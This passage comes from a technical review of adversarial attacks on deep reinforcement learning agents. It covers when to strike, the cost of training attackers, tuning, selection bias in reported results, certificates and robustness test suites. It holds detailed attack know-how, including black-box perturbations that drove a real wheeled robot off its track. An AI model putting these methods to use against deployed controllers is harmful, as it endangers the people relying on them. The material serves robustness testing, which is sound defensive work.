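The attacker must design T for each task. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, T is the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attack evaluates 200 steering angles for a single step and looks three steps ahead. It identified critical moments with 81.5 per cent accuracy. As printed, the rule uses the absolute change in T, so an action that brought the car much closer to the centre would also count as damage.

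### Strong preferences that hardly matter

In TORCS, the critical point attack tended to strike near a corner, where the car was unstable. The strategically timed attack tended to strike on a straight road, where the victim strongly preferred one steering angle but a mistake did little harm.

A policy's probabilities show which action it has learned to take, but they don't measure the cost of taking another. Training can push the probability of an action close to 1 even if that action is only slightly better than the others. Consider two made-up moments on a drive:

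| Moment | Probability of best action | Probability of worst action | Preference gap | Points lost if the victim takes the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Entering a bend | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the attacker strikes only on the straight road and removes one point each time. A threshold of 0.4 would also allow strikes at the bend, but the attacker may have used them all up before the car gets there.

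A DQN victim's Q-values are more informative. If they are accurate, max Q − min Q equals the discounted reward that the victim loses when one strike makes it take the worst action. But the softmax distorts this measure by compressing large differences towards 1. As in the critic attack, the Q-values also don't account for later strikes.

*Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents* (Yu, Chen and Lin, 2023) gives an example in which the victim makes three decisions and the attacker can attack at two of them. Without an attack, the victim ends with a reward of 1. The victim values both options equally at the first decision, so the preference and value rules attack at the second and third, which reduces the reward to −1. The best attack targets the first decision instead, sending the victim down a path where a second attack, at the third decision, reduces the reward to −10.

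Both rules also depend on the victim being reasonably good. Yu and colleagues describe a victim whose Q-values are backwards, so it always takes the worst action and any attack that changes its behaviour can only help it.

### Learning when to strike

Sun and colleagues also trained an attacker, called the antagonist, that needs neither a prediction model nor a danger score. For each state, it outputs a number p and a target action a′. If p is above 0.5 and the antagonist has strikes left, it computes a perturbation that makes the victim take a′. The antagonist's reward is −r at every step, so it can learn which strikes lower the victim's reward later.

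Its network doesn't receive the number of strikes left, although the best decision depends on it. A fairly good opportunity may be worth taking with four strikes left but not with one.

The table gives the number of strikes that each attack needed to reduce the victim's return substantially, according to Sun and colleagues.

| Task | Strategically timed attack | Critical point attack | Antagonist |
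|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | – |
| Inverted pendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Hopper | – | – | 1 |
| Walker2d | – | – | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | – | – | 5 |

The strategically timed attack only works on policies that choose from a list of actions, so it can't be used on the robots. For the comparison in TORCS, Sun and colleagues trained a victim that chose among seven steering angles.

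The Atari counts appear to cover one life or one point, not a whole game. Six strikes made up 9 per cent of the steps in Pong, which implies about 67 steps, whereas Kos and Song's games lasted about 1,250 frames. At two strikes per point, an attacker would need 42 strikes to make the victim lose 21–0.

The strikes may also be larger than those in other robot tests. Sun and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack and did not report ε, so the single strike on Hopper may exceed the usual budget of 0.075. One bad action can be enough in Hopper because a fall ends the episode. HalfCheetah's episode continues after a fall, so five strikes can do lasting harm only if they leave the robot in a position it recovers from slowly or not at all.

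*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning With Decoupled Adversarial Policy* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2023) trains two policies for the attacker. One chooses when to strike, and the other chooses the worst action for the victim. Zheng and colleagues classify the attack as white-box. According to *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the attack takes its perturbations from a database built in advance, which should make each strike quick.

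*ATS-O2A* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule for the timing and trains only the choice of action. The rule averages the usual preference gap with the difference between the highest action probability and the mean. With n actions, the mean is always 1/n, so the second part adds no information beyond the highest probability. A further check cancels the strike if the victim's next action would be the same with and without it. This requires trying both actions from the same state, which is easy in a simulator but impossible in a live system.

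Yu and colleagues instead train only the timing. Their attacker chooses between striking and waiting, and FGSM supplies the perturbation. The attacker's reward is −r at each step, minus a penalty λ for each strike. A larger λ leads to fewer strikes, and if λ is too large, the attacker never strikes. The penalty replaces a fixed limit on strikes, so the attacker doesn't have to count them. But their proof that the two versions are equivalent treats the limit as an average over episodes, so a single episode can exceed it.

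A trained timer can improve a heuristic even without a limit on strikes. In the earlier two-step example, MinBest would have done more damage if it had struck only in s2.

### Rules and trained timers at equal attack rates

Sun and colleagues compared how many strikes attacks needed for a similar effect, not how much damage they did with equal numbers of strikes. The tests of ATS-O2A don't settle which attack does more damage either. They rank attacks by an index that combines strike frequency, success rate and lost return, and ATS-O2A didn't always produce the lowest return. In MsPacman, DQN victims scored 10 points under ATS-O2A and 350 under the strategically timed attack. In Space Invaders, they scored 310 under ATS-O2A and 145 under the strategically timed attack.

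Yu and colleagues compared the methods more directly by testing them on DQN victims in four Atari games, with the rules' thresholds adjusted so that every method attacked the same share of steps. All methods used FGSM with ε = 0.01 and changed only the newest of the victim's four input frames. The table shows average returns over ten episodes.

| Game | Share of steps attacked | Random timing | Value rule | Preference rule | Trained timer |
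|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.9% | 15.4 | 15.7 | −11.4 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1,292 | 1,018 | 398 | 104 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 978 | 662 | 746 | 362 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 8,981 | 7,014 | 3,495 | 446 |

The trained timer did the most damage in all four games. In Pong, it made the victim lose every point by attacking fewer than one step in 25. The result is least certain in Seaquest, but the timer's lead over the value rule there is still more than twice its standard error. The timer did not simply attack the steps with the largest preference gaps or values, so it had learned something that the rules don't capture.

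Attacks that strike at the same share of steps may not strike the same number of times, because a longer episode allows more strikes. The test also covers only the timing of the original attacks. Lin and colleagues pushed the victim towards its least preferred action, while FGSM here only pushed it away from its most preferred one, so their complete attack might have done better than the preference rule did in this test.

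These timers had trained for 200 million frames, as many as the victims. After only 10 million, they clearly beat the simple rules in Pong and Riverraid, except at attack rates below about 20 per cent in Riverraid, where the rules did better. In the other games they were only competitive. With full training, the timer beat the rules in Riverraid at an attack rate of 17.9 per cent, so its earlier weakness at low rates was probably due at least partly to too little training.

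When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with perturbations computed on a substitute network, the perturbations often failed, and timing made little difference outside Pong. In Pong, the trained timer still worked well, cutting the score to −17.2 by attacking at 3.1 per cent of steps. In the other games, no method did better than random timing. In Riverraid, the victim still scored 7,069 points against a timer that attacked at 96 per cent of steps.

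### Searching for critical states

Jiang and colleagues find critical states by training a mask that either lets the victim act or replaces its action with a random one. They train the mask to lower the victim's return as much as possible, within upper and lower limits on the number of replaced actions. The critical states are those where the mask replaces the action. Unlike the preference rule, this method measures how much a mistake lowers the return over the rest of the episode.

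They use the mask to train an opponent in a two-player game, giving the opponent extra reward for disturbing the victim in those states. The opponent can't alter the victim's observations. An observation attacker could use the same search to choose when to act, but the results might not carry over exactly. Random actions reveal states where an average mistake is harmful, while an attacker who can choose the action would also want states where only one rare action is disastrous.

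An attacker can also choose which readings to change. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Spreading the perturbation evenly over all the robot's readings barely affected the result, but concentrating the same budget on readings of the area in front of the robot caused it to run into hazards and kept it from reaching the goal. Their trained attacker, STAR, learns a mask over the readings, so "state-aware" refers to which parts of an observation it changes, not when it attacks.

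## What does it cost to train an attacker?

Yu and colleagues trained their timers for 200 million frames. Attackers that perturb every step have had much shorter training runs, but researchers usually train dozens or hundreds of them and keep only the strongest. The total cost has four parts:

- Environment steps are the steps in the game or simulator that the attacker needs for practice.
- Victim queries are the times the attacker has to run the victim's network on some input.
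- Computing time covers the simulator, the networks and any gradients.
- Tuning runs are complete training runs with different settings.

A developer testing their own policy has a copy of the victim and a simulator, so the number of queries hardly matters and the main requirement is computing time. An outsider without a copy has to query the real victim at every practice step. The walker acts every 0.008 seconds, so 2 million steps on a physical version would take about 4.4 hours of continuous walking, plus the time to pick the robot up after each fall.

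### Preparing an attack and carrying it out

Most heuristics need no preparation. FGSM computes one gradient at each time step. Sun and colleagues used ten iterations for most other heuristics on undefended Atari victims and 30 on defended ones. Testing a robot over 50 episodes takes at most 50,000 time steps, so even a 30-iteration search computes at most 1.5 million gradients, all through a network with two small hidden layers.

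Robust Sarsa needs more computation because it has to train a value function first, and Zhang and colleagues trained 30 of these for each victim. However, the value functions learn from the undisturbed victim, so a tester can record its episodes once and use them for all 30. Trained attackers can't easily share experience this way because each one changes what the victim does, and PPO discards every batch of experience after learning from it.

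| Attack | Training before the attack | Work at each attacked step |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | One gradient |
| 30-step PGD | None | 30 gradients |
| Robust Sarsa | Up to 30 value functions | A gradient search |
| SA-RL | 100 to 200 attackers | One pass through the attacker's network |
| PA-AD | 50 attackers on robots | One pass through the director's network, plus a gradient search |

Once trained, SA-RL takes the least computation of these attacks to run against a small network. Its network for the walker has about 6,300 weights, slightly more than the victim's. Each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the victim, so a 30-step search takes about 60 passes, while SA-RL needs only one pass through its own network. PA-AD loses this advantage because it still has to search for each perturbation.

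### A single training run

Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of attacker for 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and for 5 million on Ant. They timed the runs on GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards.

| Robot | Steps | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2 million | 1.92 hours | 1.46 hours |
| HalfCheetah | 2 million | 1.76 hours | 1.40 hours |
| Ant | 5 million | 4.88 hours | 3.76 hours |

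SA-RL took 0.96 hours per million steps on Walker2d and 0.98 on Ant. Since these rates are nearly equal, Ant's runs took longer because they had more steps, not because Ant has 111 readings per observation and Walker2d has 17.

PA-AD took 20 to 24 per cent less time to train, even though it computes a gradient at every step. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its smaller network. But if both attackers use two layers of 64 units, PA-AD's network for Walker2d has only about a tenth fewer weights, because it chooses six torques instead of 17 perturbations. The smaller network therefore probably doesn't explain the whole saving.

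On Atari, the attackers trained for 5 million frames against DQN victims and 10 million against A2C victims. The victims had trained for 6 million and 10 million frames respectively, so training an attacker took about as much experience as training its victim.

The researchers chose all these training budgets in advance, so the step counts don't show how many steps an attacker needs. SA-RL used its whole budget on Atari and still did little more damage than random noise.

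### Tuning multiplies the cost

Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, and a tester can't know in advance which ones will produce a strong attacker. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rates of the attacker's two networks, a bonus for random behaviour, and whether the learning rates fell over time. The last two settings had two options each, which gives four combinations. With 100 to 200 attackers per victim, they could therefore try about 25 to 50 pairs of learning rates with each combination.

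Zhang and colleagues don't state how long they trained each attacker. The table below gives rough estimates, assuming the step counts and speeds reported by Sun and colleagues. The last column gives the time on a single graphics card.

| Attack and robot | Attackers | Estimated total steps | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-RL, Walker2d | 100–200 | 200–400 million | 8–16 days |
| SA-RL, Ant | 100–200 | 500–1,000 million | 20–41 days |
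| PA-AD, Walker2d | 50 | 100 million | 3 days |
| PA-AD, Ant | 50 | 250 million | 8 days |

The walker had trained for only 2 million steps, so finding its SA-RL attacker probably took 100 to 200 times as much experience as training the walker. This is still practical for a developer, because the runs are independent and 100 graphics cards would finish the whole Walker2d search in two to four hours. An outsider practising on a physical walker would need 19 to 37 days of continuous walking.

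The amount of training required also limits how many victims researchers can test. The ATLA paper covers 28 victims, and by the same estimate, training attackers for them took between 8 and 15 billion steps. Zhang and colleagues had picked each victim from 21 policies using only noise and heuristic attacks. Using SA-RL to attack all 21 candidates for each victim would have taken 21 times as many steps.

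Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL attackers on Walker2d with 216 combinations of two learning rates, the bonus for random behaviour and PPO's clipping constant. Only one attacker brought the walker's average return into the range from 1,000 to 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the 4,472 it earned without an attack. Random noise with the same budget lowered the return to 3,007, so most of the trained attackers did less damage than random noise.

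PA-AD was much easier to tune. About 10 per cent of its settings reduced the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10 per cent to between 1,000 and 2,000. A tester who tried settings from this list at random would need about ten PA-AD runs for a 90 per cent chance of getting the return below 2,000, compared with about 195 SA-RL runs. At 2 million steps per run, that is 20 million steps for PA-AD and 390 million for SA-RL. This difference is far larger than the 24 per cent that PA-AD saves on a single run.

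The search covers only one victim, and PA-AD's developers chose the settings to try, which may have favored their own method. Still, its result for SA-RL agrees with the earlier one. The best of Zhang and colleagues' 100 to 200 attackers reached 1,086 on this walker, within the range that only one of the 216 reached.

Good settings for one victim may also work poorly for another. Zhang and colleagues chose learning rates for the network that picks the attacker's perturbations in ATLA ranging from 0.01 for one Hopper victim to 0.00001 for one Ant victim. To keep the search manageable, they tried only rates between 0.3 and 3 times a reference value for each victim, so the best rate may sometimes have been outside the range. Each additional setting multiplies the number of runs, so trying three values of a fifth setting would have raised the total from 216 to 648.

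### Why strong attackers are hard to find

SA-RL has more to learn when observations are large, which was probably its main obstacle on Atari. But it also struggled in mountain car, where the observation has only two numbers. The victim loses a point at every step until the car reaches the top of the hill or the episode ends at 200 steps, so the minimum return is −200. With equal training, PA-AD lowered the return to −199.45, compared with −128 for SA-RL. PA-AD therefore kept the car from the top in nearly every episode, while under SA-RL the car usually got there.

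Sun and colleagues blame the sparse reward. The attacker earns the same at every step until the car arrives, so it gets little information about which perturbations helped. Many small changes to the observation also leave a DQN policy's action the same, so the attacker learns nothing from trying them. PA-AD instead chooses one of the car's three actions as a target and pushes the victim towards it as far as the perturbation budget allows.

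The same difference makes PA-AD stronger than SA-RL at the start of training on Ant. Averaged over ten runs, PA-AD substantially reduced the victim's return before its director had learned anything. Its gradient step is designed to change the victim's action as much as possible, so an untrained PA-AD attacker behaves much like the action-difference attack, whereas an untrained SA-RL attacker behaves like random noise. In cart-pole, which has four readings and two actions, both methods ended up equally strong, but PA-AD reached that strength sooner.

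Exploration by the attacker matters more when the victim's reward depends only on reaching a goal. On a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, Zheng and colleagues found that SA-RL needed 5 million steps to lower the victim's score from 0.99 to 0.88, while an attacker with an exploration bonus lowered it to 0.4 in half as many steps.

### A guarantee for small problems

McMahan and colleagues proved that an attacker can learn an optimal attack with "polynomial sample complexity", meaning that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. That size depends on the number of states, observations and actions. The attacker doesn't have to know the environment or the victim in advance, because it can practise on both using any standard learning algorithm with such a guarantee.

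The proof has little bearing on robots or video games because their state spaces are so large that an amount of training polynomial in the number of states can still be infeasible. If each of the walker's 17 readings could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁷ states, and visiting each of them once at the speed of the SA-RL runs above would take about 11 million years. For an Atari victim, the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits.

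McMahan and colleagues also have a result for large or infinite state spaces when both the environment and the victim are linear. In a linear environment, each state and action has a short list of known features, and the probability of every next state is a weighted sum of them. The difficulty of the attacker's problem then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

The standard attacker's MDP loses this linear structure because its transition probability, Σ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a), multiplies the victim's probabilities by the environment's. The result is quadratic even if both are linear. McMahan and colleagues avoid this by splitting each step into smaller ones. The attacker changes the observation and the victim picks an action in one step, and the environment moves in a later one. Each smaller step uses only the victim's or the environment's probabilities, so the whole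 problem stays linear and needs at most one more feature than the larger of the two original feature lists.

The victims in the robot and Atari tests are neural networks, which are not linear in any short list of features known in advance. We therefore can't use either result to predict how long SA-RL or PA-AD will take, or whether they will succeed. In practice, a neural network can do much better than the bound for finite problems suggests, because what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. McMahan and colleagues tested their attacks only on a 10 × 10 grid.

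### Training the attacker alongside the victim

Defences such as ATLA need a trained attacker during the victim's training as well as in the final test. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that this requires a second reinforcement learning run. Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. They could not tune a new set of 100 attackers after every update, so they trained each victim against one attacker, using settings from a small search.

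A more efficient attacker could reduce the number of steps this training needs. Sun and colleagues tested this by training with ATLA and PA-ATLA for only 2 million steps, or 5 million on Ant, instead of the full 5 or 10 million. The table shows the lowest return under the Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD attacks.

| Robot | ATLA, short | ATLA, full | PA-ATLA, short | PA-ATLA, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
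| Hopper | 477 | 1,232 | 1,024 | 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 516 | 1,224 | 1,072 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 856 | 2,576 | 1,670 | 3,840 |
| Ant | −18 | 220 | 2,403 | 2,986 |

With short training, PA-ATLA was more robust than ATLA on all four robots. But this advantage didn't make up for the missing training steps. The short version of PA-ATLA beat the full version of ATLA only on Ant, where the fully trained ATLA agent may have been unusually vulnerable.

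### Practising on a copy

An outsider can avoid most queries by training an imitator of the victim and attacking that instead. Snooping did this with recordings of 100 episodes, or at most 100,000 steps, which is a twentieth of the steps in one SA-RL run and less than a thousandth of the estimated steps in the search for the best attacker. The resulting attack was weaker, doing only about half as much damage as SA-RL on Walker2d.

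Part of this loss comes from Snooping's objective, which ignores rewards. Sun and colleagues suggest that the outsider train a proxy policy in the same environment, use PA-AD to train an attacker against it, and apply the resulting perturbations to the real victim. They left this for later work and note that the attack would no longer be guaranteed to be optimal. The director would learn to cause failures in the proxy that may not occur in the real victim.

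Copying the victim gave an attacker little advantage in one two-player contest between humanoid robots. Zheng and colleagues report that an opponent trained with the help of a copy of the victim won 60 per cent of its games, about the same share as an ordinary trained opponent won in their own tests.

The two-stage attack by Qiaoben and colleagues also reduces training, because one deceptive policy works against many victims. However, the attacker still needs each victim's weights or a good copy of the victim.

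### Attacking from recordings

An attacker can also replace the environment with a learned model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the victim's action. Practicing inside the model requires no queries, but small prediction errors build up over a long episode. The attacker may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, which don't exist in the real environment.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* limits this problem by predicting only one step ahead. Its attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of a task done safely, which is 6,000 steps in four of its five simulated tasks. It trains three networks:

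1. A dynamics model learns from the recordings to predict the next observation.
2. A substitute policy learns the task in the attacker's own copy of the environment, over 12,000 steps.
3. A constraint model learns to tell the substitute's states from the recorded ones, giving the recorded states a score of −1 and the substitute's states a score of +1.

The third network never sees a label for what is safe. It assumes that states which careful demonstrations avoid are likely to be dangerous. At each step, the attacker then looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

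c(f(s, π_sub(s + δ))),

where π_sub is the substitute policy, f the dynamics model and c the constraint score. The search takes 25 gradient steps through all three networks, so this attack is cheap to prepare but costs more than SA-RL at each step.

In total, the attacker uses about 18,000 steps of experience, less than a hundredth of what one SA-RL run on Walker2d uses, and never queries the victim before the attack. The table shows the average number of steps with a safety violation, out of at most 300, at a budget of 0.10. In the last column, the attacker uses the same objective but takes gradients through the real victim instead of the substitute. Results in that column and the first two are averages over 20 episodes, and the substitute's results are averages over 50.

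| Task | No attack | Random noise | Gradients from the substitute | Gradients from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

On CarCircle, the substitute worked almost as well as the victim's own network, but on DroneRun it caused only a quarter as many violations, fewer than random noise did. Across all tasks and budgets, the attack beat random perturbations in 12 of 15 cases, failing on DroneRun at two budgets and on CarRun at the smallest.

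In tests with 11 pairs of policies, attackers that learned from recordings of a different policy for the same task caused about as many violations as attackers that learned from recordings of the victim. On CarRun, the other policy's recordings sometimes worked better. Violations there are so rare that the attacker failed to learn a useful constraint from the victims' own recordings, but succeeded with recordings of another policy. The tests didn't cover recordings from a different task or a robot that moves differently.

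This attacker looks only one step ahead instead of planning for the long term. It also aims to cause safety violations rather than lower the victim's return, and violations can increase even as the return rises. As the budget on DroneRun rose, violations increased from 9 to 256 steps per episode while the victim's average return rose from 829 to 964. The paper compares the attack with random perturbations and gradient heuristics but not with SA-RL or PA-AD, so it is unknown how much less damage the attack does by skipping the training those methods require.

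Reducing the number of practice steps matters most on a physical robot, where millions of them are hard to arrange. The attack made a small wheeled robot leave an indoor track in 17 of 19 segments of 300 steps. Random noise with the same budget never did so in five segments. The attacker altered the numbers that the robot's software computes from its camera image and motion sensors, not the image itself, so a real attacker would first have to break into that software.

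## Are the comparisons fair, and what should a robustness test include?

To find a policy's worst case, researchers can use any attacker, however much access or tuning it needs. A comparison between attack methods is fair only if the methods get similar access and similar effort. Most published tables serve both purposes, but they are much better suited to finding worst cases than to comparing methods.

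### Unequal access and effort

PA-AD needs the victim's weights, while SA-RL doesn't. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend SA-RL for black-box attacks on victims with fairly small observations. PA-AD's lead over SA-RL therefore comes partly from extra information. This doesn't matter to a developer, who has the weights, but an outsider couldn't easily match PA-AD's scores.

The number of attempts also differed, with 30 for Robust Sarsa, 50 for PA-AD and 100 to 200 for SA-RL. PA-AD won most of its comparisons despite having fewer attempts than SA-RL, so the difference doesn't explain its lead. With equal numbers, SA-RL would probably have looked worse. If only one setting in 216 works, as in the search on Walker2d, 50 settings chosen at random have a 23 per cent chance of including it.

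Search effort may differ even within a single column. Sun and colleagues reuse SA-RL scores from the 2021 paper, which came from its large search, but the scores for their own PA-ATLA robots must be new. They write in their appendix that they took SA-RL's settings from the best settings for ordinary PPO, which suggests a smaller search. If so, the PA-ATLA robots faced weaker SA-RL attackers than the ATLA robots did.

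### How researchers chose the victims

Zhang and colleagues published results for the median of 21 policies, which is better than showing the best one and makes the result easier to reproduce. But they ranked the policies without a trained attacker, so the median policy could be unusually strong or weak against one. Li and colleagues chose their median victims in nearly the same way, and explain that running trained attackers on every candidate would have taken too much computation.

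The choice of defence settings is a more serious problem. For SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 robots at each penalty strength κ and kept the value whose median robot had the highest worst-case return. Choosing a defence by its test score makes it look better than it is, especially against the attacks in that test. PA-AD didn't exist yet, so it wasn't among the attacks used to choose κ. This may explain part of the large gap between Robust Sarsa and PA-AD on SA-PPO robots.

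A few published figures also look like copying errors. In the full table from 2021, two victims trained on the critic attack have exactly the same average and standard deviation under that attack as with no attack. Snooping also has identical results on two undefended Hopper policies, one with memory and one without.

### Do the results hold up in other groups' tests?

SA-RL, PA-AD and the two-stage attack each did best overall in the paper that introduced it. Developers know how to tune their own method and have a reason to keep trying until it works, so tests by other groups are valuable.

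Li and colleagues ran one such test. They trained new victims with five methods on four robots, then attacked them with two trained attackers, PA-AD and SA-RL, and four weaker attacks. PA-AD gave the lowest return for ten of the 20 victims, SA-RL for seven and Robust Sarsa, one of the weaker attacks, for three. These results support the general advantage of trained attackers. Nakanishi and colleagues also found that a trained attacker did the most damage to most of their victims.

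The size of the advantage and the ranking of the two trained attackers are less stable. PA-AD had been the stronger attack on the undefended Hopper, leaving it with 160 points to SA-RL's 636, but in the later test SA-RL left Hopper with 79 points and PA-AD left it with 823. On the SA-PPO Ant, SA-RL's lead over Robust Sarsa shrank from 901 points to 169, which is about the size of its standard error. PA-AD still beat Robust Sarsa there by about 2,000 points.

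These groups had no stake in SA-RL or PA-AD, but they were introducing defences, and a weak attacker makes a defence look good. Li and colleagues don't include the number of attackers trained per victim in their implementation details. On Humanoid, the hardest of the robots, they tested their defence against only noise and three heuristics. Robust Sarsa cut an undefended Humanoid's score from 5,227 to 910, so the heuristics were strong enough to expose an ordinary policy. Ant's results suggest that withstanding these heuristics doesn't establish that a defended policy is safe.

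### Bias from reporting the lowest of many runs

If a tester trains many attackers, runs each for 50 episodes and reports the lowest average reward, that figure will usually be too low, because the attacker that produced it was probably lucky as well as strong.

The size of this bias is easiest to calculate if all n attackers are equally good. If the victim's return has standard deviation σ from episode to episode, each attacker's average has a standard error of σ/√50. The lowest of the n averages will then fall below the true value by about

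c × σ/√50,

where c is the expected distance, in standard errors, between the mean and the lowest of n draws from a normal distribution. It is about 2.04 for n = 30 and 2.65 for n = 150.

On the SA-PPO Ant, SA-RL left the agent with an average of 2,511 points and a standard deviation of 1,117. The standard error is 158, so the lowest average among 150 equally good attackers would be about 420 points too low by chance. Robust Sarsa left the agent with 3,412 points and a standard deviation of 1,755, so the lowest average among its 30 attempts would be about 510 points too low. Correcting both scores would slightly widen the gap between them, from about 900 points to 990.

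The table repeats the calculation for the other SA-PPO robots in the same paper. A positive lead means SA-RL did more damage than Robust Sarsa.

| Robot | Possible bias, Robust Sarsa | Possible bias, SA-RL | Published lead of SA-RL | Lead after correcting both | Lead after correcting only SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12 | 296 | 54 | −230 | −242 |
| Walker2d | 40 | 426 | 900 | 514 | 474 |
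| HalfCheetah | 6 | 9 | 255 | 252 | 246 |
| Ant | 507 | 419 | 901 | 989 | 482 |

Selection bias could explain all of SA-RL's small lead on Hopper and nearly half of its lead on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the bias is negligible because the return hardly varied between episodes.

Assuming that all attackers are equally good probably overstates the bias. Each measured average is an attacker's true average plus some luck, and the winner can't have been luckier than the luckiest of all n attackers. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on the expected bias if the standard errors are equal. If one attacker is much stronger than the rest, it wins without luck and the bias almost disappears. The Walker2d search suggests that strong SA-RL attackers are rare, although its victim was undefended.

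The last column shows the case least favourable to SA-RL, in which its score has the full selection bias and Robust Sarsa's has none. SA-RL would still lead by 482 points on Ant, so selection bias alone can't explain the 900-point gap. However, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 290 points, so selection bias and ordinary chance together might explain it.

The calculation also assumes that episodes are independent, that averages over 50 episodes follow a normal distribution, and that all attackers produce about as much variation as the winner. The normal approximation is doubtful when some episodes end in an early fall and others last 1,000 steps.

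The bias matters much less for PA-AD's result on this Ant. With 50 attackers, it would be at most about 290 points, and PA-AD beat Robust Sarsa by more than 4,700.

Testing the winning attacker again on new episodes would remove the bias. Zhang and colleagues describe their published score as the lowest among all trained attackers and don't mention such a test. Another 500 episodes on Ant would take at most 500,000 steps, about a thousandth of the smallest estimate for the original search, and would reduce the standard error from 158 to 50.

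Selection bias makes the victim look weaker than it is under the winning attacker, while poor training of the attackers makes it look stronger. A corrected SA-RL score of about 2,900 on Ant would measure that attacker more fairly, but PA-AD later showed that the true worst case was far lower.

### Certificates limit the worst case from below

Apart from sampling error, an attack gives an upper limit U on the worst-case return J_ε(π), and a certificate gives a lower limit L:

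L ≤ J_ε(π) ≤ U.

A stronger attack lowers U and a better proof raises L. If the two meet, the worst case is known.

Action certification can provide L for a victim that always takes its top-rated action. If a proof covers every frame of a normal game, no attacker can change the course of that game given the same random events, so the score under the strongest attack equals the normal score.

Certifying only some of the games still limits how far an attack can lower the average score. Suppose a victim wins 100 games of Pong by 21 points each, and 95 of them are fully certified. Even if an attacker could reduce the other five to −21, the average would be (95 × 21 − 5 × 21)/100 = 18.9. If the strongest known attack lowers the average to 19.5, the worst-case average for these games lies between 18.9 and 19.5.

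The share of certified actions is less informative. A high share is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee a high score. SA-DQN's 98.4 per cent in BankHeist leaves about one frame in 62 uncertified. Once an attacker changes the action in one of those frames, the game can continue through frames that the original proof didn't cover.

The Greedy Worst-Case Reward of Oikarinen and colleagues scores a policy using proofs that an attack can't cause certain actions. It assumes that the victim always takes the lowest-rated action that the proofs don't rule out. The score can be above or below the true worst-case reward.

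The earlier two-step example shows both errors. Leaving at once earns 1 point, while continuing leads to a choice between 10 points and −10. Suppose the victim normally collects the 10 points and the proof can't rule out any action. The greedy test makes the victim leave, because leaving has the lower Q-value, giving a score of 1. The true worst case is −10 if an attacker can cause every action, but 10 if the proof was too loose and no permitted observation changes the victim's actions.

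A true lower limit would require checking every sequence of actions that the proof can't rule out. Two possible actions at each of 16 steps already make 65,536 sequences.

Proving robustness is even harder for robots, because almost any change in the sensor readings slightly changes the torques. Trying to prove that the action stays the same is therefore hopeless, and a useful proof would have to track the growing range of possible body positions through the simulator.

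### What current test suites include

Ready-made suites make robustness tests easier to run and repeat. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) introduced a library with three attacks: FGSM, PGD and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes only the few inputs that most influence the output. The library doesn't include Robust Sarsa or a trained attacker, though users can add their own attacks. Mohan and colleagues leave black-box attacks and certificates for later versions.

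Their testing procedure has strengths. They use five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 40 episodes for each of three random seeds, and the library can report the average of the worst episodes as well as the overall average. Their main score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for an undisturbed policy, so a score of 1 means no loss.

This score can hide a collapse in return that the full curve would show. For example, if a policy keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and falls to zero at 0.05, a straight line between those two points gives a score of 0.75.

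A high score also doesn't always mean that a policy is robust in a useful way. A PPO policy for highway driving scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, even when combined with defences that severely damaged other policies. Because its return never changed, the policy probably makes little use of its observations. In LunarLander, another PPO policy scored up to 1.471 under attack, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to a weak policy that small perturbations sometimes helped.

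For a DQN policy in LunarLander, FGSM did more damage than ten-step PGD: the policy scored 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD. Both attacks are designed to increase a loss computed from the policy's output, not to reduce its reward, so a more thorough search doesn't necessarily do more harm. If all the attacks in a test suite have the same objective, they can all miss the same weakness, even if they search differently.

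The adaro-rl library, from IRT SystemX, has a wider range of objectives. It includes three kinds of random noise and one-step gradient attacks on policies, value functions and Q-functions. Users can limit the change to each reading separately, which helps when the same change is harmless in one sensor and disastrous in another. The library includes neither PGD nor a trained attacker, but it has wrappers that present the environment from the attacker's side, which may make it easier to add a trained attacker.

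*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with more than 60 tasks in which testers can disturb the observed state, the reward, the actions or the environment. Every standard and robust algorithm tested on it had significant weaknesses. Testing many kinds of disturbance helps show which ones a policy can handle, but it doesn't replace a thorough search for the worst observation attack, because a broad test may include only mild versions of each disturbance.

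A tester who uses only the attacks in RoAd-RL or adaro-rl could easily judge a policy robust when a trained attacker would defeat it, as with the SA-PPO policy for Ant.

### Heuristics first, trained attackers second

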